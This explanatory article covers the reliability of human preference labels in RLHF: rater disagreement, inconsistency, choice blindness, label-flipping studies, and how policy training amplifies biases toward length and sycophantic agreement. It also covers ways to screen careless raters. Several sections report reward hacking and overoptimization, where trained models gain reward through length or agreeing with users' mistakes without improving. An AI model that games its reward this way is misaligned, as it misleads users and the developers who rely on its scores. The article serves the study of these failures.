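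Counting ties can make similar levels of agreement look very different. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the two students judging a pair gave the same label on 59 percent of pairs and picked opposite answers on 19 percent. On the remaining 22 percent, exactly one of them had no preference. Since 20 percent of all labels were "no preference," both students must have chosen it on about 9 percent of pairs. When both picked a side, they therefore agreed about 72 percent of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's summary raters.

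Developers can also raise published agreement by dropping contested items. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues excluded pairs on which even the three closest labels differed by more than two steps, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Both reasons are plausible, but agreement on the remaining pairs is a poor guide to how often raters miss things.

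Agreement can stay low even when a project uses attention checks. *HumanAgencyBench* used them and still found an alpha of only 0.32. When its researchers reviewed cases where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI judge. They suggested that workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time.

Training may matter too. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters matched an AI judge on 64 percent of 209 items, each with three possible labels, while people hired from the general public matched it on 44 percent. But the AI judge's labels were not known to be correct, and the two groups differed in education as well as training, so this is weak evidence about how carefully the raters worked.

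### The same rater on another day

Test-retest figures for preference labels are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one from a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information. Participants compared two answers to questions from their ChatGPT history, one that used facts about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

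When raters judged comparisons a second time, they preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The other 32 percent were not all reversals, because a change from a preference to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 10 points either way.

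Fatigue from a long shift is an unlikely explanation, since the original task took about half an hour. The participants were also judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Both conditions should have made it easier to choose consistently.

The result also affects how to read disagreement between people. A rater who follows a stable preference 80 percent of the time and errs at random otherwise will repeat a choice 68 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example. Two such raters with identical preferences would also agree on only 68 percent of pairs, so agreement of around 70 percent can occur without any difference in taste.

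Dsouza and Kovatchev's study provides a second, less direct comparison. Their students chose between paired answers and, at a different time, scored each answer separately on a five-point scale. On 12 percent of pairs, a student's scores favored the answer that the same student rejected when choosing directly. Two different students chose opposite answers on 19 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency. However, the task changed as well as the day, and people may weigh things differently when they see one answer at a time.

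### Unstable scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Their examples from PRISM include a greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt.

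They sorted these cases by what seemed to have gone wrong:

- 25 were "non-attitudes," meaning that the rater probably had no real preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into this group.
- 14 were "constructed preferences," which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
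- 4 were "measurement artifacts," such as a high score for an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 looked like a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

The 44 cases cannot show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. In the main analysis, 20 percent of 683 closely matching pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but about 44,000 pairs, 55 percent differed by that much.

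Carelessness may also have caused cases other than the four artifacts. The researchers classified cases largely by content, so they would count a rater who scored a greeting without thinking as having a non-attitude. Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean unstable choices, since a rater who is harsher one day may still prefer the same answer.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time.

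Two of the equivalent pairs show the difference between random error and shared bias. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22 percent of raters scored its two versions more than 30 points apart. The differences went both ways, so the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. The other pair asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of raters, 24 percent, gave its two versions very different scores, but the averages were 80 and 65 because the change in wording had moved raters in a common direction.

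One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably disagree about the reactor prompts. One version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output. Some raters may have thought the first was more clearly malicious.

### The 18.6 percent of labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the verdict of a group. For each rater, they grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

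inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

In simulations, panels of five raters decided by majority vote whether a prompt was harmful. Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random error around a shared opinion.

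This measure does not use repeated items, so a rater who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will show high variance within the theme, even if they would give each question the same score again. The measure itself may also produce part of the link with severity, since a rater who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

Ghafouri and colleagues report in an appendix that the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. There is no independent standard for which verdict is right, so a flipped verdict isn't necessarily a corrected one. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

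In PluriHarms, passed attention checks are only part of the evidence against rater inattention. The raters who passed were also consistent on clear-cut items, and inconsistency varied with wording and type of content. Raters fell along a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

This is a good argument against blaming a few people who never read anything, but a less persuasive one against blaming occasional low effort. According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when a question is hard, so a rater could be careless only on difficult items, and inattention would then vary with content too.

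### Choices that raters did not recognize

In experiments on "choice blindness," people choose between two options, and researchers then show them the one they rejected as if they had chosen it. Many people don't notice the swap. In the original 2005 study, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps as they happened.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people recruited through Prolific each chose the answer they preferred in 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer labeled as their choice and asked them to explain why they had selected it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

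Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The explanations reveal more than the headline figure:

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
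|---|---|
| A report that the answer was the wrong one | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people described their real choice even though they did not object to the swap. They may have remembered that choice and barely looked at the new page. About a fifth were clear cases of people defending the answer they had rejected. Language models sorted the cases, with manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

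The swap came after the choice, so it did not make the recorded label wrong. A person can compare two answers carefully, choose the better one and forget the details a moment later. Forgetting was especially easy here because the answers were only 50 to 500 characters long, and some pairs had very similar wording. The experiment shows that people remembered their choices poorly or had little commitment to them. That is some reason to doubt that each label reflects a firm preference, but it does not show whether people skimmed the answers or read them carefully and then forgot them. A session of 20 short comparisons also provides little evidence about fatigue.

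Wu also compared the participants' choices with the dataset's existing labels and found only 56.1 percent agreement. This is a more direct sign of unreliable labels than the swaps are, though the disagreement could reflect different standards as well as errors by either group.

### Disagreement that follows a pattern

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the standard method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a fixed preference. Zhang and colleagues challenge this in their study of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They call a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. They found that 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

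Those percentages alone do not show that raters' tastes differ. If four raters each pick the better answer 80 percent of the time and err independently, at least one will dissent on 59 percent of pairs. A stronger sign of differing tastes is that on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters judged one answer significantly better while others judged the other significantly better. Careful people rarely express a strong preference by accident, though someone clicking at random might.

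Many of the contested pairs also gave raters an obvious reason to disagree. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. In 20 percent of the MultiPref cases that the researchers coded, both answers refused the request, and raters differed over which refusal was better. Assigning causes was difficult, however. When three of the researchers coded the same cases, their agreement had a kappa of only about 0.6.

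The most common cause of disagreement identified was a difference in length between the answers, which could reflect either low effort or different tastes. If all raters had favored the longer answer, they would have agreed. But careful raters would disagree with those who followed length whenever the longer answer was worse, and raters with different tastes would also disagree. Tracking individual raters across many pairs would help distinguish the two explanations. A rater who really prefers brevity should keep choosing the shorter answer when both are correct, and should choose it again when the same pair is repeated.

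Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. This suggests that at least some disagreement depends on the pair, because a model couldn't use the text to predict mistakes that were equally likely on every pair. That disagreement might still be error, since raters make more mistakes when answers are close or hard to check.

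Dsouza and Kovatchev's results, however, suggest that the pairs themselves don't cause most of the disagreement. When the same students judged the same answers in a different format, they mostly disagreed about different items, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the two sets of disagreements. But two labels per pair give a very rough measure of how contested it is, so students could have agreed by chance in one format even on strongly contested pairs.

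## What careless labels do to the reward model and the trained model

The reward model learns only how often raters chose one kind of answer over another, not how they reached each choice, so the damage depends on what careless raters do instead of reading. The worked example on agreement shows how much this matters. In that example, 30 percent of raters are careless, and careful raters pick the better answer 80 percent of the time.

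### Careless raters who click at random

Random clickers choose the better answer half the time. The share of all labels that favor it is therefore

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the better one wins. Careful raters alone would produce a margin of ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, while the mixed workforce produces ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90. The better answer still scores higher, but the margin is about a third smaller.

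Collecting more labels for each comparison solves most of this problem. The majority of five careful raters picks the better answer 94 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven raters from the mixed workforce picks it 93 percent of the time. Random clicking roughly doubles the number of labels a developer has to buy, but it doesn't change which answer gets more votes.

Random clicking shrinks large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, though, so a serious error looks more like a minor one. If every careful rater rejects a dangerous answer, random clickers still give it 15 percent of the votes, so its margin of defeat cannot exceed ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, no matter how bad it is. A margin of 3 among careful raters falls by half, to 1.50.

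### Careless raters who choose the longer answer

Now suppose the careless 30 percent always choose the longer answer. The result depends on which answer that is.

| | Labels favoring the better answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer is longer | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86 | 1.82 |
| The better answer is shorter | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56 | 0.24 |

If each case makes up half the dataset, 71 percent of labels favor the better answer, the same share as with random clicking. A developer who knew only that figure could not tell which of the two workforces had produced the labels.

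A reward model that can detect both quality and length will give some credit to each. Call the credit for being better q and the credit for being longer l. They add up when the better answer is longer and work against each other when it is shorter:

q + l = 1.82

q − l = 0.24

The solution is about 1.03 for quality and 0.79 for length, so an answer now gains about three-quarters as much from being longer as from being better. Ten times as many labels would make the estimate of 0.79 more precise but would not shrink it, because it is an accurate measure of how this workforce votes.

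If more raters simply pick the longer answer, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a fraction c of raters do this and the rest pick the better answer 80 percent of the time. A better but shorter answer then wins (1 − c) × 0.8 of the votes, which is less than half once c exceeds 37.5 percent.

This derivation assumes that all careless raters use the same shortcut and that length is unrelated to quality. If some preferred short answers and others preferred long ones, their errors would partly cancel.

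### Flipping labels on purpose

It is hard to hire a workforce with a known share of careless raters, so researchers usually take an existing dataset and flip some of its labels, swapping the chosen and rejected answers. A flip does more harm than a random click, because a random clicker agrees with a careful rater half the time. The 30 percent of random clickers above have the same effect as flipping 15 percent of careful labels, and flipping half of all labels has the same effect as everyone clicking at random.

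Besides the choice-blindness study, Wu ran a label-flipping experiment on Anthropic's dataset. Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels on 160,800 pairs and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa-v3-base) and one with 2 billion (Gemma-2-2B). Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

The average margin halved when 16.3 percent of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. Raters clicking at random would cause that many flips if they made up about a third and two-thirds of the workforce, respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for pairs that careful raters judge correctly 80 percent of the time, the margin should halve at 22 percent flips, which is between the two results.

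Accuracy changed much less. The table gives results for the smaller model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of random clickers | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 44% |

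Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so it doesn't change when a margin falls from 1.4 to 0.2. It also hides changes that offset each other. With 10 percent of labels flipped, about 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right. Some of these would probably change in any retrained model, even with clean labels. But a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss a large loss of signal.

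Random flips also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 in the model trained on the original labels to 0.29 at 30 percent flips, then fell to 0.15 at 50 percent. Wu's main text gives 0.39 for 50 percent flips, but that is a rank correlation, so it is not comparable with the 0.16. It does suggest that a model trained on pure noise still ordered answers partly by length, though the differences between its scores were tiny.

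All these flips were added to a dataset that already contained errors, and estimates of how many vary widely. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the labels were wrong. When *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original labels, its predictions disagreed with 25 percent of them, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39 percent. None of these figures measures carelessness, because a disputed label may also be an honest minority opinion.

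### Evidence that reward models tolerate errors

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) conclude that a reward model's performance hardly suffers until 30 to 40 percent of its preference labels are randomly flipped. They tested four models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy.

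Those percentages understate the loss, because random guessing is right half the time. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70 percent. If it keeps 95 percent of that, it is right 66.5 percent of the time and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79 percent, it is right about 55 percent of the time and has lost about three-quarters of that advantage. Most of the 16 combinations of model and dataset were closer to the first case. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data.

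Shen and colleagues also explain why accuracy holds up. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50 percent, but most stayed on the same side of it. Wu measured the same shrinking margin, so the two studies differ mainly in which measure they emphasize. The noisier models were also less overconfident, which helps a developer who wants to know how far to trust a score.

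*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones instead of flipping them, which is closer to what a rater who clicks at random does. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better answer, the reward model's average score was 80 percent with a quarter of the labels random and still 72 percent with three-quarters random. Over the same range, its score fell from 68 to 55 percent on difficult chat questions, but only from 93 to 87 percent on ordinary ones. The average can therefore hide a larger drop in accuracy on hard cases.

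Models trained directly on the labels are also robust to labeling errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated raters for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests in a conversation. They used a large reward model to label pairs of answers and treated its labels as always right. They then introduced errors into the labels and trained a smaller model on them by direct preference optimization. Finally, they counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

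Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the share was below 30 percent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. Even with 45 percent of labels wrong, training improved the model overall.

In the worked example, both workforces get 29 percent of labels wrong, which would put them in the range where extra errors do limited harm. But the length-followers get 44 percent wrong on pairs where the better answer is shorter, and a model needs those pairs to learn that longer isn't better. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of error made no significant difference, but none of their three kinds systematically favored a feature such as length, so the finding doesn't apply to shared bias.

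### Errors on close pairs

Real mistakes probably aren't spread evenly across pairs the way random flips are. Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing on hard questions, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes preference errors as more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled by flipping the labels on either the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins or the 30 percent with the smallest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the large-margin pairs left most of it intact.

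That result is surprising because, in the Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label on an obvious pair produces a larger gradient than one on a close pair, and flipping the labels of a pair on which raters split evenly should change nothing. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs.

Two other experiments make it hard to generalize from this. One of Gao and colleagues' simulations made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality, and these errors did about as much harm as the same number spread evenly. *RLTHF* flipped the 25 percent of Anthropic's labels that conflicted with its reward model's predictions, along with 20 percent of the labels in OpenAI's summary data, and the models trained on the flipped labels did better.

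Part of the difference may come from how consistently raters are wrong on close pairs. Wu flipped every pair in the selected group, as if raters always chose the worse answer when the choice was close. Tired raters who guess on close pairs would get only about half of them wrong. Raters who choose by length could be consistently wrong on some close pairs, so Wu's result may apply better to raters who use shortcuts than to raters who guess.

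### Votes from a real crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used labels from real people instead of artificial errors. The task was to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. In all, 2,033 people compared pairs of short videos. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 chosen at random or 100 with the lowest agreement.

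The scores show how well the figure performed compared with one trained on the task's true reward, which would score 1.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results on every task, but choosing the highest-agreement pairs was no better than choosing at random. One plausible reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, from which the reward model has less to learn.

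The crowd also became less helpful as it agreed more. Chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round of feedback to 0.45 in the last. After the last round, figures trained on human votes did worse than figures trained on computer-generated labels, scoring 0.61 versus 0.96 for standing and 0.80 versus 0.91 for walking. The figure trained on human votes to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

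This experiment is weak evidence about careless labels. With 50 votes per pair, random mistakes largely cancel out, so even the low-agreement labels were more reliable than a single rater's choice. The researchers also didn't identify careless participants, and the participants' task, watching a few seconds of video, is much easier than reading two long answers.

None of the experiments so far trained a model on labels from people known to have been careless.

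| Experiment | Who made the original labels | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Artificial flips |
| Shen and colleagues | People or AI, depending on the dataset | Artificial flips |
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model | Three kinds of simulated error |
| *RLTHF* | People | Natural errors of unknown cause |
| Metcalf and colleagues | A paid crowd, 50 votes per pair | Natural disagreement |

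The artificial flips imitate random clicking fairly well, and the evidence of robustness to it is good. But they provide little evidence about raters who share a shortcut. Tests of methods that correct the training loss for wrong labels, such as the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), have also relied partly on simulated flips.

### Choosing answers with a damaged reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu used this method to test whether smaller margins matter in practice. For each of 200 prompts, an open model from Google wrote 64 answers, and reward models trained with different shares of their labels flipped each picked one. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers.

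With the clean reward model, selection raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50 percent flips it was practically zero. But every reward model, including the one trained on noise, gave its own choices higher scores as N increased. A developer watching only those scores would think selection was working.

The zero gain is expected, since raters who click at random provide no information. The loss at lower flip rates is more informative, but the test favors the clean reward model, which is one of the models being compared and is also used to judge the results. No person checked whether the answers it ranked higher were better.

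Random labeling errors can do more harm once a policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model. With a limited number of labels, the errors don't cancel perfectly, so the reward model will overrate some answers by chance. Training tends to push the policy toward those answers. Eventually the policy's score may keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

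In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) deliberately made 25 percent of the training labels wrong. The correct labels came from a large reward model trained on human preferences, which was also used to evaluate the results. The researchers trained five small reward models on the same mislabeled data, with different random starting points. These five disagreed much more than five trained on clean labels, which suggests that each had learned some of the noise differently.

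Averaging the five scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-N selection when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter were wrong. In policy training, a single reward model also needed a strong drift penalty, with a weight (β) of 0.2, to prevent overoptimization, and the policy then improved much less. A weight of 0.01 was enough with more cautious ways of combining the five scores, such as using the lowest. These methods protect against errors that differ between reward models. If all five models have learned from the same raters to score longer answers higher, the lowest score will also tend to be higher for longer answers.

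### How policy training enlarges a small bias

For a fixed reward model and penalty β, the best possible policy has a known formula. If p_start is the probability that the starting policy gives to an answer, the trained policy gives it

p_trained = p_start · e^(score / β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(margin / β). A smaller β allows a stronger push, so even a modest margin can produce a large change in behavior.

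In this example, a question has a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and the starting policy gives each half the time. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the correct answer. It uses the margins derived earlier and adds a workforce in which half the raters pick the longer answer.

| Raters | Margin for the correct answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | Over 99% |
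| 30% click at random | 0.90 | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| 30% follow length | 0.24 | 56% | 62% | 72% |
| 50% follow length | −0.41 | 40% | 31% | 16% |

Stronger training nearly makes up for random clicking. It helps much less when 30 percent of raters pick the longer answer, and when half of them do, it makes the policy worse than it was before training. With 30 percent of such raters, training at β = 0.25 would also raise the share of long answers from 50 to 96 percent on questions where length doesn't affect quality.

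Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to their hypothesis about rater state. In their example, altered judgment raises the preference for an answer from 50 to 53 percent, which adds only 0.12 to the margin. But at β = 0.1, that would more than triple the answer's odds and raise its share from 50 to 77 percent. These figures are for an ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it.

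Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for any trait of an answer, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. The change in how often the trait appears is

change = Cov(trait, e^(score / β)) / Z

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher values of e^(score / β). It is calculated over the answers that the starting policy would give. For weak training, the rule has a simpler approximation:

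change ≈ s · (1 − s) · gap / β

where s is the share of answers that have the trait before training, and the gap is their average score minus that of the other answers. With s at 50 percent, a gap of 0.79 and β = 1, the trait becomes about 20 percentage points more common. If only 2 percent of answers have it, the increase is about 2 points. Length is easy to amplify because almost any model writes answers of varying length, while a mistake that a model almost never makes gives training little to work with.

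A trait can become more common without being the reason for the high score. If long answers contain more invented details than short ones, rewarding length will also make invented details more common, even if no rater liked them. Strong training gives enormous weight to the highest scores through the factor e^(score / β), so a few very highly rated answers can make a trait more common even when answers with that trait score lower on average.

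The rule also implies that random clicking can reverse the direction in which training moves a policy. In an invented example, the user is mistaken in each of ten prompts. On nine of them, careful raters slightly prefer the answer that agrees with the user, by 57 to 43 percent. On the tenth, agreeing would be dangerous, and only 5 percent prefer it. The average margin is −0.04, so weak training makes agreement slightly less common overall. If 30 percent of raters click at random, the average margin becomes +0.03, and training makes agreement more common. The preferred answer stays the same on every prompt, but random clicking shrinks the one strong preference against agreeing more than the nine mild preferences for it. This reversal happens only when the strong and mild preferences nearly balance.

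Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

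The second result is partly a check of the mathematics, because a reward model that prefers agreement will select responses that agree. The first matters more because it shows that reward models in use have biases of this kind. Shapira and colleagues didn't trace these biases to careless raters. A rater may share the user's misconception, or may read carefully and find agreement more supportive. Their theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

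### Length in trained models

An older paper, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), gives the clearest example of amplification from human labels. It used comparisons from WebGPT, an early OpenAI project on answering questions using web searches. Raters had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7 percent of pairs. But a reward model trained on these labels gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Policy training then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2 percent of the gain in score came from higher scores among answers of similar length.

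As with the Chatbot Arena votes, careless or careful raters could have produced the 55.7 percent figure, and the training result would be the same either way.

Singhal and colleagues studied how a slight preference for longer answers came to dominate the reward model's scores. The model was unsure about most pairs, and it was confident mostly on pairs where length predicted its choice. Length is easy to learn, while the other reasons for raters' choices vary from one question to the next. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length from these labels.

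The pattern was weaker in two other datasets, whose labels came from website votes and from an automatic procedure. On technical questions, for example, about half the gain in score was unrelated to length. The degree of amplification therefore depends on what else the reward model can learn from the data.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common way for policies to gain reward without improving. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that four newer reward models favored concise solutions to school mathematics problems. They picked the correct solution 75 to 85 percent of the time when it was the concise one, and 56 to 71 percent of the time when it was the verbose one. An older model favored verbose solutions, picking the correct one 84 percent of the time when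 it was verbose and 50 percent when it was concise.

Developers may have overcorrected for length, or shorter answers may have tended to be better in the newer training data. Either way, policy training would amplify the preference for short answers by the same formula, and a model could learn to leave out explanations that users need.

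## Catching careless raters and rewarding careful ones

Policy training can enlarge a small bias in the labels, so it is better to deal with careless judging before the labels are used for training. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual ways to estimate label quality, including agreement between raters and tasks with known answers. When quality is too low, companies retrain the raters or discard their labels. These methods are harder to apply to preference labels than to labels for photographs of cats and dogs, because most pairs of responses have no official right answer.

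### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to check the rater. Suppose a company gives each rater 20 gold pairs and sets a pass mark of 14. If a is the rater's accuracy on such pairs, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum over k from 14 to 20 of C(20, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 questions right.

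| Accuracy on gold pairs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The test stops most people who guess on everything. It is much less likely to stop someone who reads 70 percent of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If that rater is right 80 percent of the time when careful, their overall accuracy is 71 percent and they have about a 65 percent chance of passing.

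A longer test separates guessers from good raters more reliably. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, a guesser passes less than 1 percent of the time and a rater with 80 percent accuracy passes 96 percent of the time. But frequent short tests can fail good raters. Someone with 80 percent accuracy who takes the 20-question test every month has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in a year.

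Whether a rater who always picks the longer answer passes depends entirely on which gold pairs the company chose. This rater always passes if the longer answer is right in 14 or more of the 20 pairs, and always fails if it is right in only ten. Gold pairs therefore have to include enough cases in which the longer answer is worse, and enough in which the more heavily formatted or more confident answer is worse.

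A balanced set also makes it possible to compare a rater's accuracy on the two halves. A rater who picks the longer answer because of its length on 30 percent of comparisons would get about 86 percent right when the better answer is longer and 56 percent when it is shorter. With ten pairs of each kind, the expected gap is only three questions, which could easily be chance. With a hundred of each, the expected gap is 30 questions, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

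Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have a nearly certain answer and look just like ordinary tasks. To find candidates, they choose the pairs for which a reward model's predicted probability is furthest from 50 percent, and they suggest that experts then remove the bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the tenth where it was most certain.

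Choosing the pairs a reward model is most certain about is an easy way to find gold questions. But if the model favors length, the longer answer will win in many of those pairs, and raters who just pick the longer answer will do well on them. This method also leaves out close pairs, where people probably satisfice most, so gold scores may overstate how carefully someone handles hard comparisons.

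Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific to compare their gold questions with "instructed" questions, which tell the rater to pick a certain option. For each type, they compared accuracy on ordinary pairs between raters who got every check right and raters who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the gold questions.

This gap is expected, since a skimming rater can still spot an instruction, but some of it may reflect skill. Priya, who could not work out compound interest in the credit card example, would miss a gold question about interest for the same reason she misses ordinary ones. A company can learn from a low score that a rater's labels are poor, but not why.

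Raters can also learn from each other which questions are gold questions, and this is easier when there are few of them. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred.

### Repeated items

A company can also show a rater the same pair twice, which requires no answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this method with having an expert judge a sample of the rater's pairs. As before, η is the share of comparisons the rater treats carefully, and the rater guesses on the rest. The chance that the rater matches the expert is

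½ + ½ · c · η

where c is the average of 4 · (p − ½) · (q − ½), and p and q are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert choose answer A. The chance that the rater repeats an earlier choice is

½ + ½ · (1 − δ) · η

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater gives a different answer the second time.

Suppose p and q are both 0.8, so that c is 0.36. A rater who is always careful matches the expert 68 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons matches 64 percent of the time, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. On three public datasets, *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 pairs per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's labels, and the company might do just as well to hire the expert to label the pairs.

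Repeated items look far better in theory. With δ at 0.02, the value in the paper's main payment simulations, the careful rater repeats 99 percent of choices and the other rater 89 percent. Real raters may be much less consistent. In the test-retest study of personalized chatbot answers, participants repeated only 68 percent of their choices. If careful raters are that inconsistent, 1 − δ is also 0.36, and the company learns no more from a repeated item than from an expert's label. Raters may be more consistent when they have only two options, since that study also counted changes to a tie.

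Raters who choose by length always pass a check that shows them the same pair of answers twice, even if the company swaps the order. A rater may also recognize the pair and remember the earlier choice.

### Time per task

Timing checks can identify ratings submitted too quickly for the rater to have read the answers, such as a comparison of two 600-word answers made in 20 seconds. They can't detect a rater who clicks quickly and then lets the timer run, which some hourly pay arrangements reward.

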